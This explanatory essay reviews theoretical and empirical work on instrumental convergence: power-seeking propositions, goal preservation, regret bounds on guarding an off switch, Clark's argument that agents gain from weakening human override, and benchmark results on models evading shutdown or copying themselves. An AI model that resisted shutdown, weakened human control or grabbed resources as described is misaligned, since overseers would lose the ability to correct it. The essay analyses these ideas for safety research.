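| A offers every lottery that B offers, and more (inclusion) | Strict |
| A also lets the agent adjust any of B's lotteries slightly in every direction (interiority) | Absolute |
| A offers everything in a relabelled copy of B, and more (permuted inclusion) | Weak |

Suppose a robot will paint a wall red, green or blue. Position A allows red or green, and position B allows only red. A is never worse than B, because it offers everything B does, and it is strictly better for robots that prefer green to red. This is the idea behind Proposition 1, on inclusion. If the robots' preferences are random, half of them prefer green to red and choose A. The other half prefer red to green and are indifferent, because both positions offer red. If they decide by tossing a coin, half of them also choose A, for a total of 75%.

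Proposition 2 concerns interiority. Suppose B gives each colour a one-third chance, while A lets the robot raise the chance of any colour to 80%. Under A, the robot can also shift B's probabilities slightly towards any colour. Any robot that prefers some colours to others can gain by shifting probability from a worse colour to a better one, so almost every random agent chooses A.

Such an agent will also accept a small enough loss or risk to reach A. Tarsney suggests that survival, information and resources often provide power of these kinds. An agent that survives can usually choose to do nothing, and so get whatever would have happened without it. It can also ignore information it doesn't need. Money or energy may help with almost any goal. But he accepts that real choices rarely satisfy inclusion or interiority exactly, because most actions rule out something that another action would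 have kept possible.

The two results also require the same outcome to be available by different routes. If the robot valued "red after choosing A" differently from "red after choosing B", neither position would offer the other's lotteries. Gallow allows such preferences, which is one reason the two philosophers' results differ. Tarsney grants that an agent with a strong enough aversion to seeking power might refuse it, which would make absolute convergence false. He expects the weaker kinds of convergence to hold, because if we know nothing about an agent, it is no more likely to be averse to power than attracted to it.

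Permuted inclusion covers more cases. Suppose B allows only red and A allows only green or blue. A doesn't include B, but if we swap the labels "red" and "green", B's only option becomes one of A's. Proposition 3 then follows by the same kind of exchange argument as Turner and colleagues' theorems. A random agent is equally likely to prefer B or its relabelled copy, and A includes every option in that copy, so the agent is at least as likely to choose A as B.

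However, the extra lotteries may not make A any more attractive. In Tarsney's counterexample, B gives red a 1/2 chance, green 1/3 and blue 1/6. A lets the agent choose between two lotteries, which give red, green and blue chances of 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6, or 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. Swapping red and green turns B's lottery into the first of A's. Blue has the same chance in all three lotteries, so the choice depends only on whether the agent prefers red or green. Agents that prefer red choose B, and those that prefer green choose A. These preferences are equally likely, so agents would choose A just as often without its second lottery. Tarsney proves in Proposition 4 that combining relabelling with interiority restores strict convergence.

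### When options cannot be ranked

All these power relations leave many pairs of positions unranked. Tarsney proves that no convergent goal, power or otherwise, can rank every pair.

His proof compares two kinds of influence. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. In one position, the agent can rule out any one outcome, which leaves the other nine equally likely. In the other, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/4, which leaves the other nine at 1/12 each.

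An agent that is easy to please might value one outcome at 0 and the rest at 1. Ruling out the bad outcome gives it an expected utility of 1, while making one good outcome likelier gives it 11/12. An agent that is hard to please might value one outcome at 1 and the rest at 0. Ruling out a bad outcome gives it 1/9, while making the good outcome likelier gives it 1/4.

Nearly all random agents will choose to rule out an outcome if nearly all of them are easy to please, and to make one more likely if nearly all are hard to please. Tarsney's conditions allow both possibilities, so no ranking of the two positions predicts the choice in every case.

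We can often make a prediction if we know more about the agents. For example, if the ten utilities are independent and equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, about 89% of agents prefer to make their favourite outcome more likely. This figure depends on how we draw the utilities, and we can't determine the right way to draw them from the two positions.

#### Near-absolute power

An agent's means are easier to predict if it has a good chance of gaining almost complete control. Tarsney defines absolute power as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Absolute power guarantees an agent its favourite outcome, so no position is worth more to it, whether it is easy or hard to please. The ability to bring about nearly any outcome with near certainty is almost as valuable.

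Even so, an agent may not seek such power if failure would leave it much worse off. Suppose its best outcome is worth 1, failure is worth 0 and it already expects 0.5. It should try for absolute power if its chance of success is above 50%, but if it already expects 0.95, it needs a chance above 95%. Tarsney therefore expects instrumental convergence to be less informative in a world like today's, where even the most powerful people cannot get close to absolute power and trying to gain more is often risky.

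Gaining power in this sense doesn't always mean taking it from others. Tarsney imagines a group of friends ordering a pizza who would all go along with any topping one of them suggested, so each has absolute power over the order. When people want different things and refuse to defer to one another, one person's power does limit another's. But Tarsney has not worked out exactly when seeking power would lead an agent to disempower others.

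### Must a rational agent keep its goals?

According to a common argument for goal preservation, summarized in *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making*, an agent that cares only about maximizing its utility function will never knowingly take an action that alters that function, because it would then stop maximizing the original one. This argument does not rely on the agent's desires being random.

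The claim that an agent will never change its own goals is too strong. Gallow describes an agent whose only goal is to press the left of two buttons as often as possible. Pressing either button makes the agent want to press the other one instead, so it cannot pursue its goal without changing that goal.

In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) go further and argue that even in ordinary cases, instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to keep its goals. They distinguish means-rationality, which is taking suitable means to one's ends, from ends-rationality, which is choosing those ends for good reasons. The argument for instrumental convergence appeals only to means-rationality.

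In a simplified version of an example from Southan and colleagues, Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. She will lose this goal overnight unless she presses a button on the first day. She paints all day but doesn't press the button, and on the second day she stops painting. They argue that she was never irrational, because she worked towards her goal for as long as she had it.

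In an online discussion of *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, a critic argued that Marian was irrational when she decided not to press the button, because she still wanted a blue wall at that moment and had to press the button to get one. Southan and colleagues had anticipated this objection. They answer that an agent may rationally set itself up to fail at a goal if it will no longer have that goal when the failure happens.

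The critic replies that means-rationality concerns whether an agent takes the means to its goals, not whether it eventually achieves them. This fits the standard definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013). The critic has the better argument, because a blue wall is still one of Marian's ends when she decides about the button.

For predicting what an artificial agent will do, it matters more how the agent evaluates the future. Suppose it makes paperclips and could change its goal to baking cakes. If it judges every future state by its present goal, it maximizes

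E[Σ V₀(s_t)],

where V₀ is its present way of valuing states and s_t is the state at time t. Switching to cakes would mean fewer paperclips, so it has a reason not to switch. If it instead judges each state by whatever goal it will have at that time, it maximizes E[Σ V_t(s_t)]. It might then welcome a goal that is very easy to achieve. An agent that considers only the next step may also have no reason to protect its goal.

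In the same discussion, Southan said that the argument does not predict what agents will do, and agreed that keeping a goal usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it. The timing problem therefore challenges the claim that rationality *requires* preserving goals, but it gives little reason to expect that an agent planning by its present goals would abandon them.

### What does it mean to promote a goal?

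Bostrom argues that acquiring resources promotes almost any goal. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* (2024), Nathaniel Sharadin asks what "promotes" means here. Arguments like Bostrom's also appear outside AI. The political philosopher John Rawls, for example, argued that people have reason to want certain basic goods whatever else they want from life.

The obvious answer is that an action promotes a goal if it makes success more likely, but more likely than what? Sharadin considers three possible baselines, using a job candidate called Artie:

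- **Doing nothing.** Suppose Artie will get the job only if he does nothing. On this baseline, doing nothing cannot promote his goal, because it cannot be more likely to succeed than itself.
- **Not taking the action.** Suppose an email to either the department chair or the dean would secure the job, and Artie will write to the dean if he doesn't write to the chair. Writing to the chair then makes no difference to his chances and so doesn't count as promoting his goal, although it guarantees success.
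- **The probability just beforehand.** Artie, now employed, has about a 91% chance of tenure, because he will probably publish regularly. Publishing only sporadically would give him a 75% chance, so it would count as working against his goal. But never publishing would leave him with a 0.1% chance.

Sharadin's preferred solution is that an action promotes a goal only in comparison with a particular alternative. For example, publishing sporadically promotes getting tenure compared with never publishing, but not compared with publishing regularly.

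This makes the claim about resources harder to establish. Gallow gives the example of an agent whose only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible. Acquiring a fleet of lorries might promote this goal compared with doing nothing, but it would only delay the milk compared with walking to the shop. Sharadin concludes that existing accounts of promotion do not support Bostrom's alarming conclusion, and thinks that any reasons agents have to acquire extreme amounts of resources are probably very weak.

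The objection is effective against a list of things that would be useful to have, because such a list omits the alternatives. It is much weaker against Tarsney's results, which already compare one option with another. A defender of Bostrom can also specify the comparison. For example, an agent that wants to calculate as many digits of pi as possible might do better by building more computers first than by starting immediately on a single computer, depending on how much time it has and what the computers cost.

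### An agent that already has goals

The theorems describe an agent that has a complete set of preferences and always chooses the best available means of satisfying them. Gallow sets aside the possibilities that an intelligent system might perform tasks without desiring anything, and that a system trained for a task might be more likely to want to do that task than to have any other particular desire. Tarsney also leaves open whether the goals of real artificial agents will be anything like random.

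Developers know something about what their systems will do. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. When he asked whether it would consider giving every living person tumours to speed up its research, it refused, citing unnecessary harm. A model's answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of how a more powerful system would act, but it suggests that training on human text makes some responses much more likely than others. Treating an agent's goals as a random draw ignores this information.

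None of these models includes a training objective, a dataset or a learning algorithm, so they cannot show whether training would produce a rational agent or which preferences it would have.

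## What would a proof of necessity have to contain?

To prove that every system trained on a certain kind of objective must learn to avoid its off switch, one would have to specify which systems, objectives and environments the proof covers. A result about planners applies to a trained network only if training has made it a planner. The proof also could not cover a model trained only to predict recorded text, for example, because avoiding an off switch would not lower that model's loss.

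A proof would have to define the behaviour without referring to whether it helps the system. If "gaining resources" means obtaining whatever the task requires, every successful system gains resources by definition. "Controlling more computers at the end of the task than at the start" is a better definition, because a system could succeed without meeting it.

The proof must then establish the minimum loss from lacking the behaviour, which is how much worse the best policy without it does than the best policy overall. Showing that the behaviour helps isn't enough, because the system may have a substitute that is nearly as good.

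Finally, a proof must show that training brings the system close enough to the best achievable score for that loss to matter. This is hard to guarantee for large neural networks, because poor exploration or delayed rewards can leave them far below the best score. A measurement can sometimes replace the guarantee. No policy succeeds more than 100% of the time, so a system that succeeds in 98% of episodes has a regret of at most 0.02, however it was trained. But such measurements can't prove the necessity claim, because it also covers systems that nobody has tested.

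### A bound on how often a behaviour must occur

A short calculation shows how these parts fit together. It is an illustration, not a published theorem. Suppose a policy decides at the outset whether to use behaviour B, and uses it with probability p. Let V* be the best achievable expected score, and suppose that doing without B costs at least Δ. The policy's expected score is then at most V* when it uses B and at most V* − Δ when it does not, so overall it is at most

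pV* + (1 − p)(V* − Δ) = V* − (1 − p)Δ.

The policy's regret is therefore at least (1 − p)Δ. If its regret is at most ε, it follows that

p ≥ 1 − ε/Δ.

If Δ is 0.1, a policy with a regret of at most 0.02 must use B at least 80% of the time. If regret can be as high as 0.1, the policy might never use B. Only a regret of zero forces it to use B every time.

In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) proves an exact version for a choice between two actions. The better action succeeds with probability u₁ and the worse one with probability u₂. If the policy chooses the worse action with probability w, its regret as a share of the best achievable success rate is w(u₁ − u₂)/u₁.

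The loss Δ must be a minimum over episodes, not an average. Suppose skipping B causes a loss of 0.2 in half of all episodes and no loss in the other half. The average loss is 0.1, but a policy that can tell the two kinds of episode apart can skip B half the time with no regret.

### Keys and off switches

Task-specific means often meet these requirements easily. Suppose the door agent succeeds 90% of the time with the key and never without it. Δ is then 0.9, and an agent with a regret of at most 0.02 must fetch the key at least about 98% of the time. Even a poor agent with a regret of 0.45 must fetch it at least half the time.

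An agent must be switched on to fetch anything, but most agents stay on without doing anything about it. A proof would have to show that the agent must act to prevent shutdown, for example by guarding the switch. If a passer-by would press the switch in 1% of episodes, guarding it adds at most 0.009 to the expected score. An agent with a regret of 0.02 might therefore never guard the switch. To guarantee that it does so at least 90% of the time, its regret would have to be below 0.0009.

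Substitutes for guarding the switch reduce Δ further, because Δ compares guarding with the best alternative. For example, the agent might finish before the passer-by arrives, or ask the passer-by to wait. Treating guarding and its substitutes as a single behaviour, "lowering the chance of shutdown", would increase Δ and make necessity easier to prove, but that behaviour would then include walking quickly to finish before the passer-by arrives.

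In other environments, avoiding shutdown would be as necessary as the key. If the passer-by pressed the switch in half of all episodes and guarding it were the only protection, Δ would be 0.45, and an agent with a regret of 0.02 would have to guard the switch about 96% of the time. So a proof is possible for particular environments, but it depends on how often shutdown would interrupt the task and what else the agent can do about it.

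### The good regulator theorem

Researchers have been trying for decades to prove that good performance requires a particular internal structure. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, Conant and Ashby (1970) claimed to show that anything that successfully controls a system must contain a model of it. They thought their theorem changed model-making "from optional to compulsory", and hoped it would give the study of the brain a theoretical basis.

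In Conant and Ashby's set-up, a system is in one of several states, each with a fixed probability. A regulator responds to the state with an action, possibly at random, and the state and action together determine the outcome. They measure success by the entropy of the outcomes, which is lower when the outcomes are more predictable. An optimal regulator makes this entropy as low as possible.

If a regulator in some state sometimes takes an action that leads to outcome 1 and sometimes one that leads to outcome 2, it is not optimal, because moving a little probability towards whichever outcome is more common overall would lower the entropy of the outcomes. Every action that an optimal regulator takes in a given state must therefore lead to the same outcome, so it can drop all but one of these actions without raising the entropy. This leaves a function from states to actions, which Conant and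 Ashby count as a model of the system.

Conant and Ashby's proof works, but its conclusion is much weaker than their title suggests. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) points out that the function could assign the same action to every state. Someone who keeps a room dark by closing the shutters once and ignoring the weather would then count as modelling the weather. Low entropy is also different from success, because a heating system that always leaves the house freezing produces perfectly predictable outcomes. Conant and Ashby acknowledge that some optimal regulators may not be models, although they call these "unnecessarily complex".

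Thobani (2024), in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, argues that the definition of a model is so permissive that it covers systems that do not use a model. The same objection applies to the internal model principle, a related result in control engineering. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) notes that there is generally no equally strong version of that principle for nonlinear systems without further assumptions about their structure.

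Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) repair the theorem in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* by changing what it means to have a model. They prove that if an agent can keep itself and its environment within an acceptable range, an observer can interpret the agent's internal states as beliefs about the environment that change consistently with what it senses. The result covers simple robots that seem to work without any model, but only because the beliefs may be trivial. The observer also has to choose what counts as acceptable, so the beliefs are partly something the observer attributes to the agent.

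A proof about side-behaviours could fail in the same way. If every robot that uses its battery counts as "acquiring resources", the claim that all successful robots acquire resources is true but uninteresting.

### Theorems about world models

More recent theorems use a definition that a system could fail to meet. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) considers agents that make good decisions after their environment changes. In the paper, a causal model specifies which variables affect which others, and with what probabilities. Researchers can compare such a model with the real environment and find that the model is wrong.

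Richens and Everitt consider an agent that makes one decision, such as a diagnosis, which does not affect the environment. When the environment changes, the agent knows what has changed and must decide well without retraining. These changes include setting or shifting any variable, and random mixtures of these. The best decision must also depend on how the environment behaves. Richens and Everitt prove that, in almost all problems of this kind, if the agent decides optimally after every change, its decisions determine a complete causal model of everything that affects its utility. If the agent has a small regret instead, its decisions determine an approximate model, whose errors grow in proportion to the regret.

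The proof looks for the point at which the agent changes its decision. For example, suppose a doctor scores one point for each correct guess about whether a patient has a disease. After a certain treatment, an unknown share r of patients still have it. The doctor visits wards in which a share q of the patients have had the treatment and everyone else certainly has the disease. The doctor knows q but cannot tell the patients apart, so the best guess is "ill" when

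1 − q + qr > 1/2.

If the doctor switches from "healthy" to "ill" when q falls below 62.5%, r must be 20%. A doctor who switched at a different value of q would lose points in some wards. An observer can therefore work out from the guesses alone what the doctor knows about the treatment.

This result has almost every part of a proof of necessity, but it concerns agents that are already robust and does not guarantee that training will produce them. Richens and Everitt say explicitly that an incentive to learn a causal model does not mean that an agent trained with a simple reward will learn one. If the training data do not contain enough information to work out the model, the agent cannot learn it and will not adapt well.

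#### Agents with many goals

Richens, Abel and colleagues prove a similar theorem for agents that can pursue many goals in one environment. The environment has finitely many states and its rules don't change. The agent can see which state it is in and can get from any state to any other. A goal is a sequence of subgoals, such as going to the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher, or a choice between several such sequences. Its depth n is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence. For every goal up to some maximum depth, the agent's probability of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible, where δ is its failure rate.

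Let P be the true probability that a given action in a given state leads to a particular next state. Richens and colleagues show how to calculate an estimate P̂ from the agent's choices alone, with an error of at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For example, if P is 0.2, n is 101 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most about 0.06. An agent with a failure rate δ of 0.9 would have to handle goals of depth 901 for the same bound to hold. Handling deeper goals therefore requires a more accurate model, even if the agent often fails.

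The method works by offering the agent bets. Suppose that pushing a sticky door opens it 30% of the time. A robot must predict whether the door will open more than r times in ten pushes, then push it ten times, closing it after each success. The robot succeeds if its prediction is correct.

| r | Chance of at most r | Chance of more than r | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 85% | More than 1 |
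| 2 | 38% | 62% | More than 2 |
| 3 | 65% | 35% | At most 3 |
| 4 | 85% | 15% | At most 4 |

An optimal robot switches at r = 3, which shows that the probability is about 0.3. Choosing wrongly at r = 2 would lower its success rate from 62% to 38%, a loss of about 38% of the best achievable rate, so a robot that loses less than that must choose correctly. A proof needs wrong choices to cause some minimum loss, and the bets themselves ensure this. The proof requires the agent to do well only on a small set of such bets, not on every goal of the same depth.

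The theorem has an exception for short-sighted agents. Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent is optimal only for goals it must reach immediately after its first action, its policy contains no information about the exact transition probabilities. This is because the agent can choose the action most likely to work without knowing that action's probability of success.

They also tested the method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents completely failed at some goals at every depth tested, so they did not satisfy the theorem's assumptions. Even so, the average error of the recovered model fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals, at roughly the rate the theorem predicts for the worst case. This is encouraging, but a 20-state environment is weak evidence about the real world.

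### Extensions and criticisms from 2026

The original theorem assumed that the agent never acts at random and can see the whole state of its environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions, provided that the failure rate is below one half. At one half, an agent could choose between the two predictions by tossing a coin, and its choices would reveal nothing.

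Cifuentes also points out that the theorem holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, because the goals still refer to the true states. The agent can wander at random and eventually complete the required trials without ever knowing where it is, so the only intelligent part of its policy is the bet at the start. What the agent must know depends heavily on how the goals are worded. If they refer to what the agent observes, an optimal agent may not need to know the true probabilities. Cifuentes adds that the theorem might also fail if the agent is penalized for taking too long.

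Nayebi requires good performance only on average over a set of tests, and allows random policies. One of his results concerns memory. Suppose an agent sees a red or blue light, each equally often, and must later bet on whether a door will open. The door opens 90% of the time after red and 10% after blue. An agent that has forgotten the colour wins half its bets, while one that remembers wins 90%. The forgetful agent therefore falls 44% short of the best achievable success rate, and any agent with a smaller average shortfall, or regret, must preserve some information about the colour. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) studies a related question about agents that must infer which situation they are in from their own experience.

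Nayebi concludes more generally that such a theorem cannot show that an agent must make distinctions its tasks never test. This limit applies directly to side-behaviours. *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (2026) reaches a compatible result. If an agent is competent only at a limited set of tasks, its policy must encode a partial world model covering the actions relevant to those tasks.

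Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, question whether real agents can meet the original assumptions. They prove that no failure rate below 1 covers goals of every depth if an agent is not optimal, ignores its history, and always makes the same choice given the same state and goal. Small shortfalls can compound quickly, so an agent that completes each step 99% as often as the best policy has less than 1% of that policy's chance of completing 500 independent steps in a row.

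This counts against applying Richens and colleagues' theorem to imperfect agents with very long goals, where its conclusion would be strongest. It does not refute the theorem itself, which fixes a maximum depth in advance. Lu and colleagues instead derive guarantees for individual transitions on which an agent performs well, and accept that its model of everything else may be completely wrong.

These theorems show that capability can require a system to contain certain information, a kind of side-product that the objective need not specify. They do not show that the system must use this information in any particular way. Richens and colleagues say that their theorem does not establish that an agent plans with its world model. An agent might have to know how often people press off switches without having any tendency to stop them. The theorem also does not cover permanent shutdown, because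 it assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other.

### Would a system without these tendencies be capable enough to matter?

Some AI safety researchers make a similar argument for necessity, based on capability. They accept that people might build a system that never seeks resources or resists interference, but expect it to be too weak to do anything very important. They argue that resources and survival are useful because of how the world works, regardless of the training method. They conclude that a powerful search for ways to achieve a difficult goal will find them, and that a system that doesn't use them will lose to one that does.

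This argument requires no guarantee about training because it considers only systems that are already highly capable. It is also partly right. Suppose an agent runs long data-processing jobs, half of which run out of disk space and fail unless it obtains more. If jobs fail for no other reason, an agent that never obtains more space has a regret of 0.5. To keep its regret to at most 0.05, the agent must obtain space for at least 90% of the jobs that need it. If its computers often crash, it may also have to save copies of its work. These are modest examples of acquiring resources and protecting itself from interruption.

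But the regret bound implies only that the agent does what the jobs require. Taking ten times as much disk space as necessary would not raise the score, so the agent can leave the extra space alone without losing anything. If it can get the space it needs just as quickly by asking an administrator, it can also do without unauthorized access at no loss. And if staff stop one job in 200, an agent that always lets them do so loses at most 0.005, so it could have a regret of 0.01 without ever resisting.

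A proof therefore depends on what "capable enough to matter" means. If it means being able to succeed while people are trying to stop the system, any system that matters will be able to overcome resistance, but only by definition. If it means being able to do most scientific research or run a company, the proof has to show how much worse the best restrained system would do at those tasks. The loss may be small for writing software and much larger for competing with rivals who use every available means.

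Defenders of the argument can reply that difficult tasks are too varied for a system to learn a separate habit for each obstacle. It would need a general skill of finding and removing obstacles, and a person with an off switch would be one more obstacle. This is a serious reason to expect capable systems to *be able* to resist shutdown, but it is less clear that they must be inclined to. A programming agent might understand that taking over more computers would improve its chances of finishing a program, yet just write the program, because training shaped it to write code and not to maximize the probability that the code gets written.

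The regret bound allows such an agent as long as its restraint rarely lowers its performance much. Whether training would produce such an agent and whether its restraint would hold in new situations both depend on how its training generalizes, not just on its capability.

Removing restraints from a system can never lower its best achievable score, because the system can ignore the extra actions it gains. For some objectives, such as calculating as many digits of pi as possible in a century, those actions might help enormously. This does not show that every highly capable system is unrestrained, but it does give people who care only about performance a reason to build less restrained systems. The concern is therefore about their choices as well as about optimization.

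#### A recent argument about human override

In *The Veto Variable*, Clark (2026) argues that even an agent with a harmless goal can have an incentive to weaken human control. If people might override the agent, and it expects an override to make it less successful, then a lower chance of override is better for its goal, other things being equal. Clark derives this directly from the agent's need to keep pursuing its goal, without assuming that its goals are random.

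The argument requires an agent that maximizes expected success, treats its goal as settled, and sees no value in having people correct its mistakes. Its goal also must not depend on the welfare of the people who can override it. Suppose such an agent expects people to stop 2% of its otherwise successful projects. Preventing this would save those projects but, as with the coffee robot and retaliation, the agent has no reason to try if it expects the attempt to make more projects fail than it saves.

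The sign can also change if the agent values correction. If people would rescue another 5% of its projects from failure, their control would raise its success rate by 3 points overall, and removing that control would make the agent worse off. Clark accepts that the argument does not cover agents that are uncertain about their objectives in the right way, and that a prediction requires the size of an incentive as well as its direction. Clark gives conditions under which tolerating human control causes some loss, but a proof of necessity would also need to show that this loss is larger than the agent's regret.

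### Does capability force behaviour beyond the task?

Scoring highly on tasks with a definite end does not require a system to keep seeking resources afterwards. Any highly capable system could be given a rule to give up everything it has acquired and switch itself off when the task ends. If the score depends only on what happened before that point, the modified system would score exactly the same.

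The construction fails if scoring continues. Suppose the system performs 50 tasks in a row and is scored on the total, and computers it obtains during one task speed up the next. Giving them up after each task would lower its score, so a strong enough capability bound could force it to keep them until the last task. A system that must run a company indefinitely has no last task, and keeping some resources would be part of the job. It would still need no more than the company could use, but that could be a lot if the objective is open-ended, such as maximizing profit.

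The construction also does not show that training would find the system that switches itself off. This system and the one that hoards resources score equally well in training, as the short-term and long-term shop agents do, so we cannot use the regret bound to predict which one training will produce.

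## Does more training on an objective bring more instrumental behaviour?

Researchers can give the same test to versions of a system saved at several stages of training. If optimization by itself produced drives towards survival and resources, later versions should show more of them. A narrower prediction is that training makes a behaviour more common when it raises the score and the system tries it often enough to be rewarded. A clear fall in instrumental behaviour during training would refute the first prediction, but it would count against the second only if the behaviour had been raising the score.

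### Hide-and-seek

*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI trained simulated agents to play hide-and-seek among movable boxes and ramps. At each step the hiders earned 1 point if the seekers could see none of them and lost 1 point otherwise. The seekers' score was the reverse. For the first 40% of each game the seekers could not move and nobody scored. The only other reward term was a penalty for leaving the play area, so the agents earned nothing directly for touching a box or a ramp. They nevertheless learned to use both as their strategies went through six stages.

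| New behaviour | Games played when it appeared |
|---|---|
| Hiders run away and seekers chase them | From the start |
| Hiders build shelters from boxes | About 25 million |
| Seekers use ramps to climb into the shelters | About 100 million |
| Hiders lock the ramps far away before building | About 110 million |
| Seekers climb a locked ramp onto a box and ride the box to the shelter | About 380 million |
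| Hiders lock every spare box before building | Later still |

The agents played against copies of themselves, so each new behaviour by one team changed which behaviours earned reward for the other. Locking ramps did not help the hiders until the seekers had learned to climb them. The later stages are therefore a response to better opponents as well as to more training.

The agents' skills with boxes and ramps were specific to hide-and-seek. Locking a ramp helps an agent hide, but it would be useless for most other goals. The skills didn't transfer reliably even to other tasks in the same simulated world. Baker and colleagues retrained the agents on five such tasks and compared them with agents trained from scratch and agents trained to explore. The hide-and-seek agents did slightly better than both on three tasks. On a task that required building a shelter, they learned slightly more slowly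 than agents trained from scratch, although hiders had been building shelters for millions of games.

In one variant of the game, the agents learned a behaviour closer to a general-purpose means. Hiders had to protect food from the seekers, and they learned to use the preparation time to push the immobile seekers into a corner and wall them in with boxes. The researchers had expected them to build a large fort around the food. Disabling an opponent helps with many goals, but these agents had learned to do it only in this game. None of the agents could be switched off, so the experiment provides no evidence about shutdown.

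The progression also depended on the training set-up. The standard version processed 64,000 short stretches of play per update. With 16,000 or fewer, training never converged, although the game and its incentives were the same. In another test, the researchers withheld information about hidden objects from the part of the algorithm that estimates future rewards. With the same amount of computing, the agents never got past the stage where seekers use ramps.

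### What a language model says it would do

InstrumentalEval, a benchmark that Yufei He and colleagues published in 2025, tests language models for the use of general-purpose means. It has 76 scenarios in six categories: evading shutdown, hacking computer systems, making copies of itself, hiding unwanted behaviour, strategically appearing aligned, and deception. A second language model, the judge, scores each answer from 0 to 1 for instrumental behaviour. The instrumental rate is the share of answers that score at least 0.5.

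He et al. asked whether models trained with reinforcement learning were more likely to pursue instrumental goals. Comparing different companies' finished models can't settle this, because the models also differ in size, data and safety training. Alparslan et al. avoided this problem by giving the same 76 scenarios to 16 successive versions of one open model, OLMo-3-7B-Think. Its developers first trained it on example answers (supervised fine-tuning), then taught it to favour the better of two answers (preference optimization), and finally used reinforcement learning on problems whose answers can be checked automatically, such as mathematics and code.

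The table gives half of the versions, as scored by GPT-4o.

| Version | Instrumental answers out of 76 | Rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| After supervised fine-tuning | 19 | 25.0% | 15.8–35.5% |
| After preference optimization | 29 | 38.2% | 27.6–48.7% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 50 | 29 | 38.2% | 27.6–50.0% |
| Step 200 | 35 | 46.1% | 34.2–57.9% |
| Step 450 | 27 | 35.5% | 25.0–46.1% |
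| Step 800 | 17 | 22.4% | 13.2–31.6% |
| Step 1,375 | 13 | 17.1% | 9.2–25.0% |
| Final release | 9 | 11.8% | 5.3–19.7% |

Alparslan and colleagues describe the rate as rising during preference optimization and early reinforcement learning, then falling. The evidence that reinforcement learning contributed to the rise is weak, because most of the increase came before it began and the peak is only six answers above the level after preference optimization. The versions on either side of the peak, at steps 175 and 275, scored 34.2% and 38.2%. Apart from the peak, the rate stayed between 34% and 41% up to step 450.

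The later fall is clearer. In 13 scenarios, the model gave an instrumental answer after supervised fine-tuning but the final release did not, and in three the reverse happened. If each of these 16 changes had been equally likely to go either way, a split at least this uneven would occur about 2% of the time.

The paper's abstract and body give different p-values for the fall. The abstract reports 0.015 from a paired t-test and 0.03 from a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which does not assume normally distributed differences. The body reports 0.009 and 0.02. All four are below the usual threshold of 0.05, but according to the body, the tests were only for a fall. Testing for a change in either direction would roughly double the values, raising the abstract's Wilcoxon result to about 0.06. The average score fell less steeply than the rate, from 0.30 to 0.22, so some answers may have dropped to just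 below the 0.5 threshold.

Alparslan and colleagues also tested a larger model in the same family, with 32 billion parameters, at two points. Its rate of instrumental answers fell from 35.5% after supervised fine-tuning (interval 25.0–46.1%) to 22.4% in the final release (13.2–32.9%). They tested no versions in between, so we can't tell whether the rate rose first. The larger model gave eight more instrumental answers than the smaller one at each point. This might mean that size raises the rate while reinforcement learning lowers it, but 76 scenarios are too few to be confident.

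#### How far to trust the scores

Alparslan and colleagues had a second judge, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, score the same answers. At the peak, the two judges agreed on only 42 of the 76, or 55%. By the final release they agreed on 67, or 88%, which the researchers take as a sign that the final answers are easier to classify.

The agreement figures suggest a more serious problem, because their simplest explanation is that Gemini scored nearly every answer close to zero. It may have applied a much stricter standard, or something may have gone wrong with its scoring. A judge that never labelled any answer instrumental would have agreed with GPT-4o on 41 answers at the peak and on exactly 67 at the end. Gemini's agreement with GPT-4o is identical to that hypothetical judge's at 10 of the 16 versions and within three answers of it at the other six. The average difference between the two judges'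 scores is also almost the same as GPT-4o's average score throughout. The rise and fall therefore depend on GPT-4o's scores alone. Human ratings of a sample of answers, which Alparslan and colleagues recommend, would help to show which judge was more accurate.

The study also limited each response to 1,024 tokens. OLMo-3-7B-Think writes out its reasoning before it answers, so a version that reasons longer could reach the limit before it states a plan. If reinforcement learning lengthened the model's reasoning, the limit could have lowered the later scores without any change in the model's plans.

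The researchers also checked whether the wording of the prompts explained the result. They labelled 41 of the 76 prompts as harmful in tone and noted which ones served a social good or presented people as obstacles. Together these labels explained about 15% of the variation in scores. A simple classifier could also identify the harmful prompts 75% of the time from their scores across the 16 versions. When the researchers removed the pattern the classifier was using, its accuracy dropped to 51%, but the fall in the average score remained.

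These checks add less than they seem to. Every version answered the same prompts, so wording could matter only if the versions reacted to it differently. In the second check, the averages for all 16 versions were the same to three decimal places before and after the removal. If the method subtracted each version's average first and restored it afterwards, the averages would always stay the same, and the check could not have removed the fall.

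### What the reward paid for

Even if GPT-4o's labels are right, the OLMo-3 result refutes only the simple rule that more optimization brings more drives. The reinforcement learning rewarded correct answers to self-contained problems. A plan to copy itself to another server would not have helped the model solve an equation, so the reward would not have favoured such plans. Alparslan and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may instead have narrowed the range of things the model writes, making already uncommon answers rarer. If so, the fall in instrumental behaviour is a by-product of that narrowing, and training on a task where extra servers raise the score could increase such behaviour.

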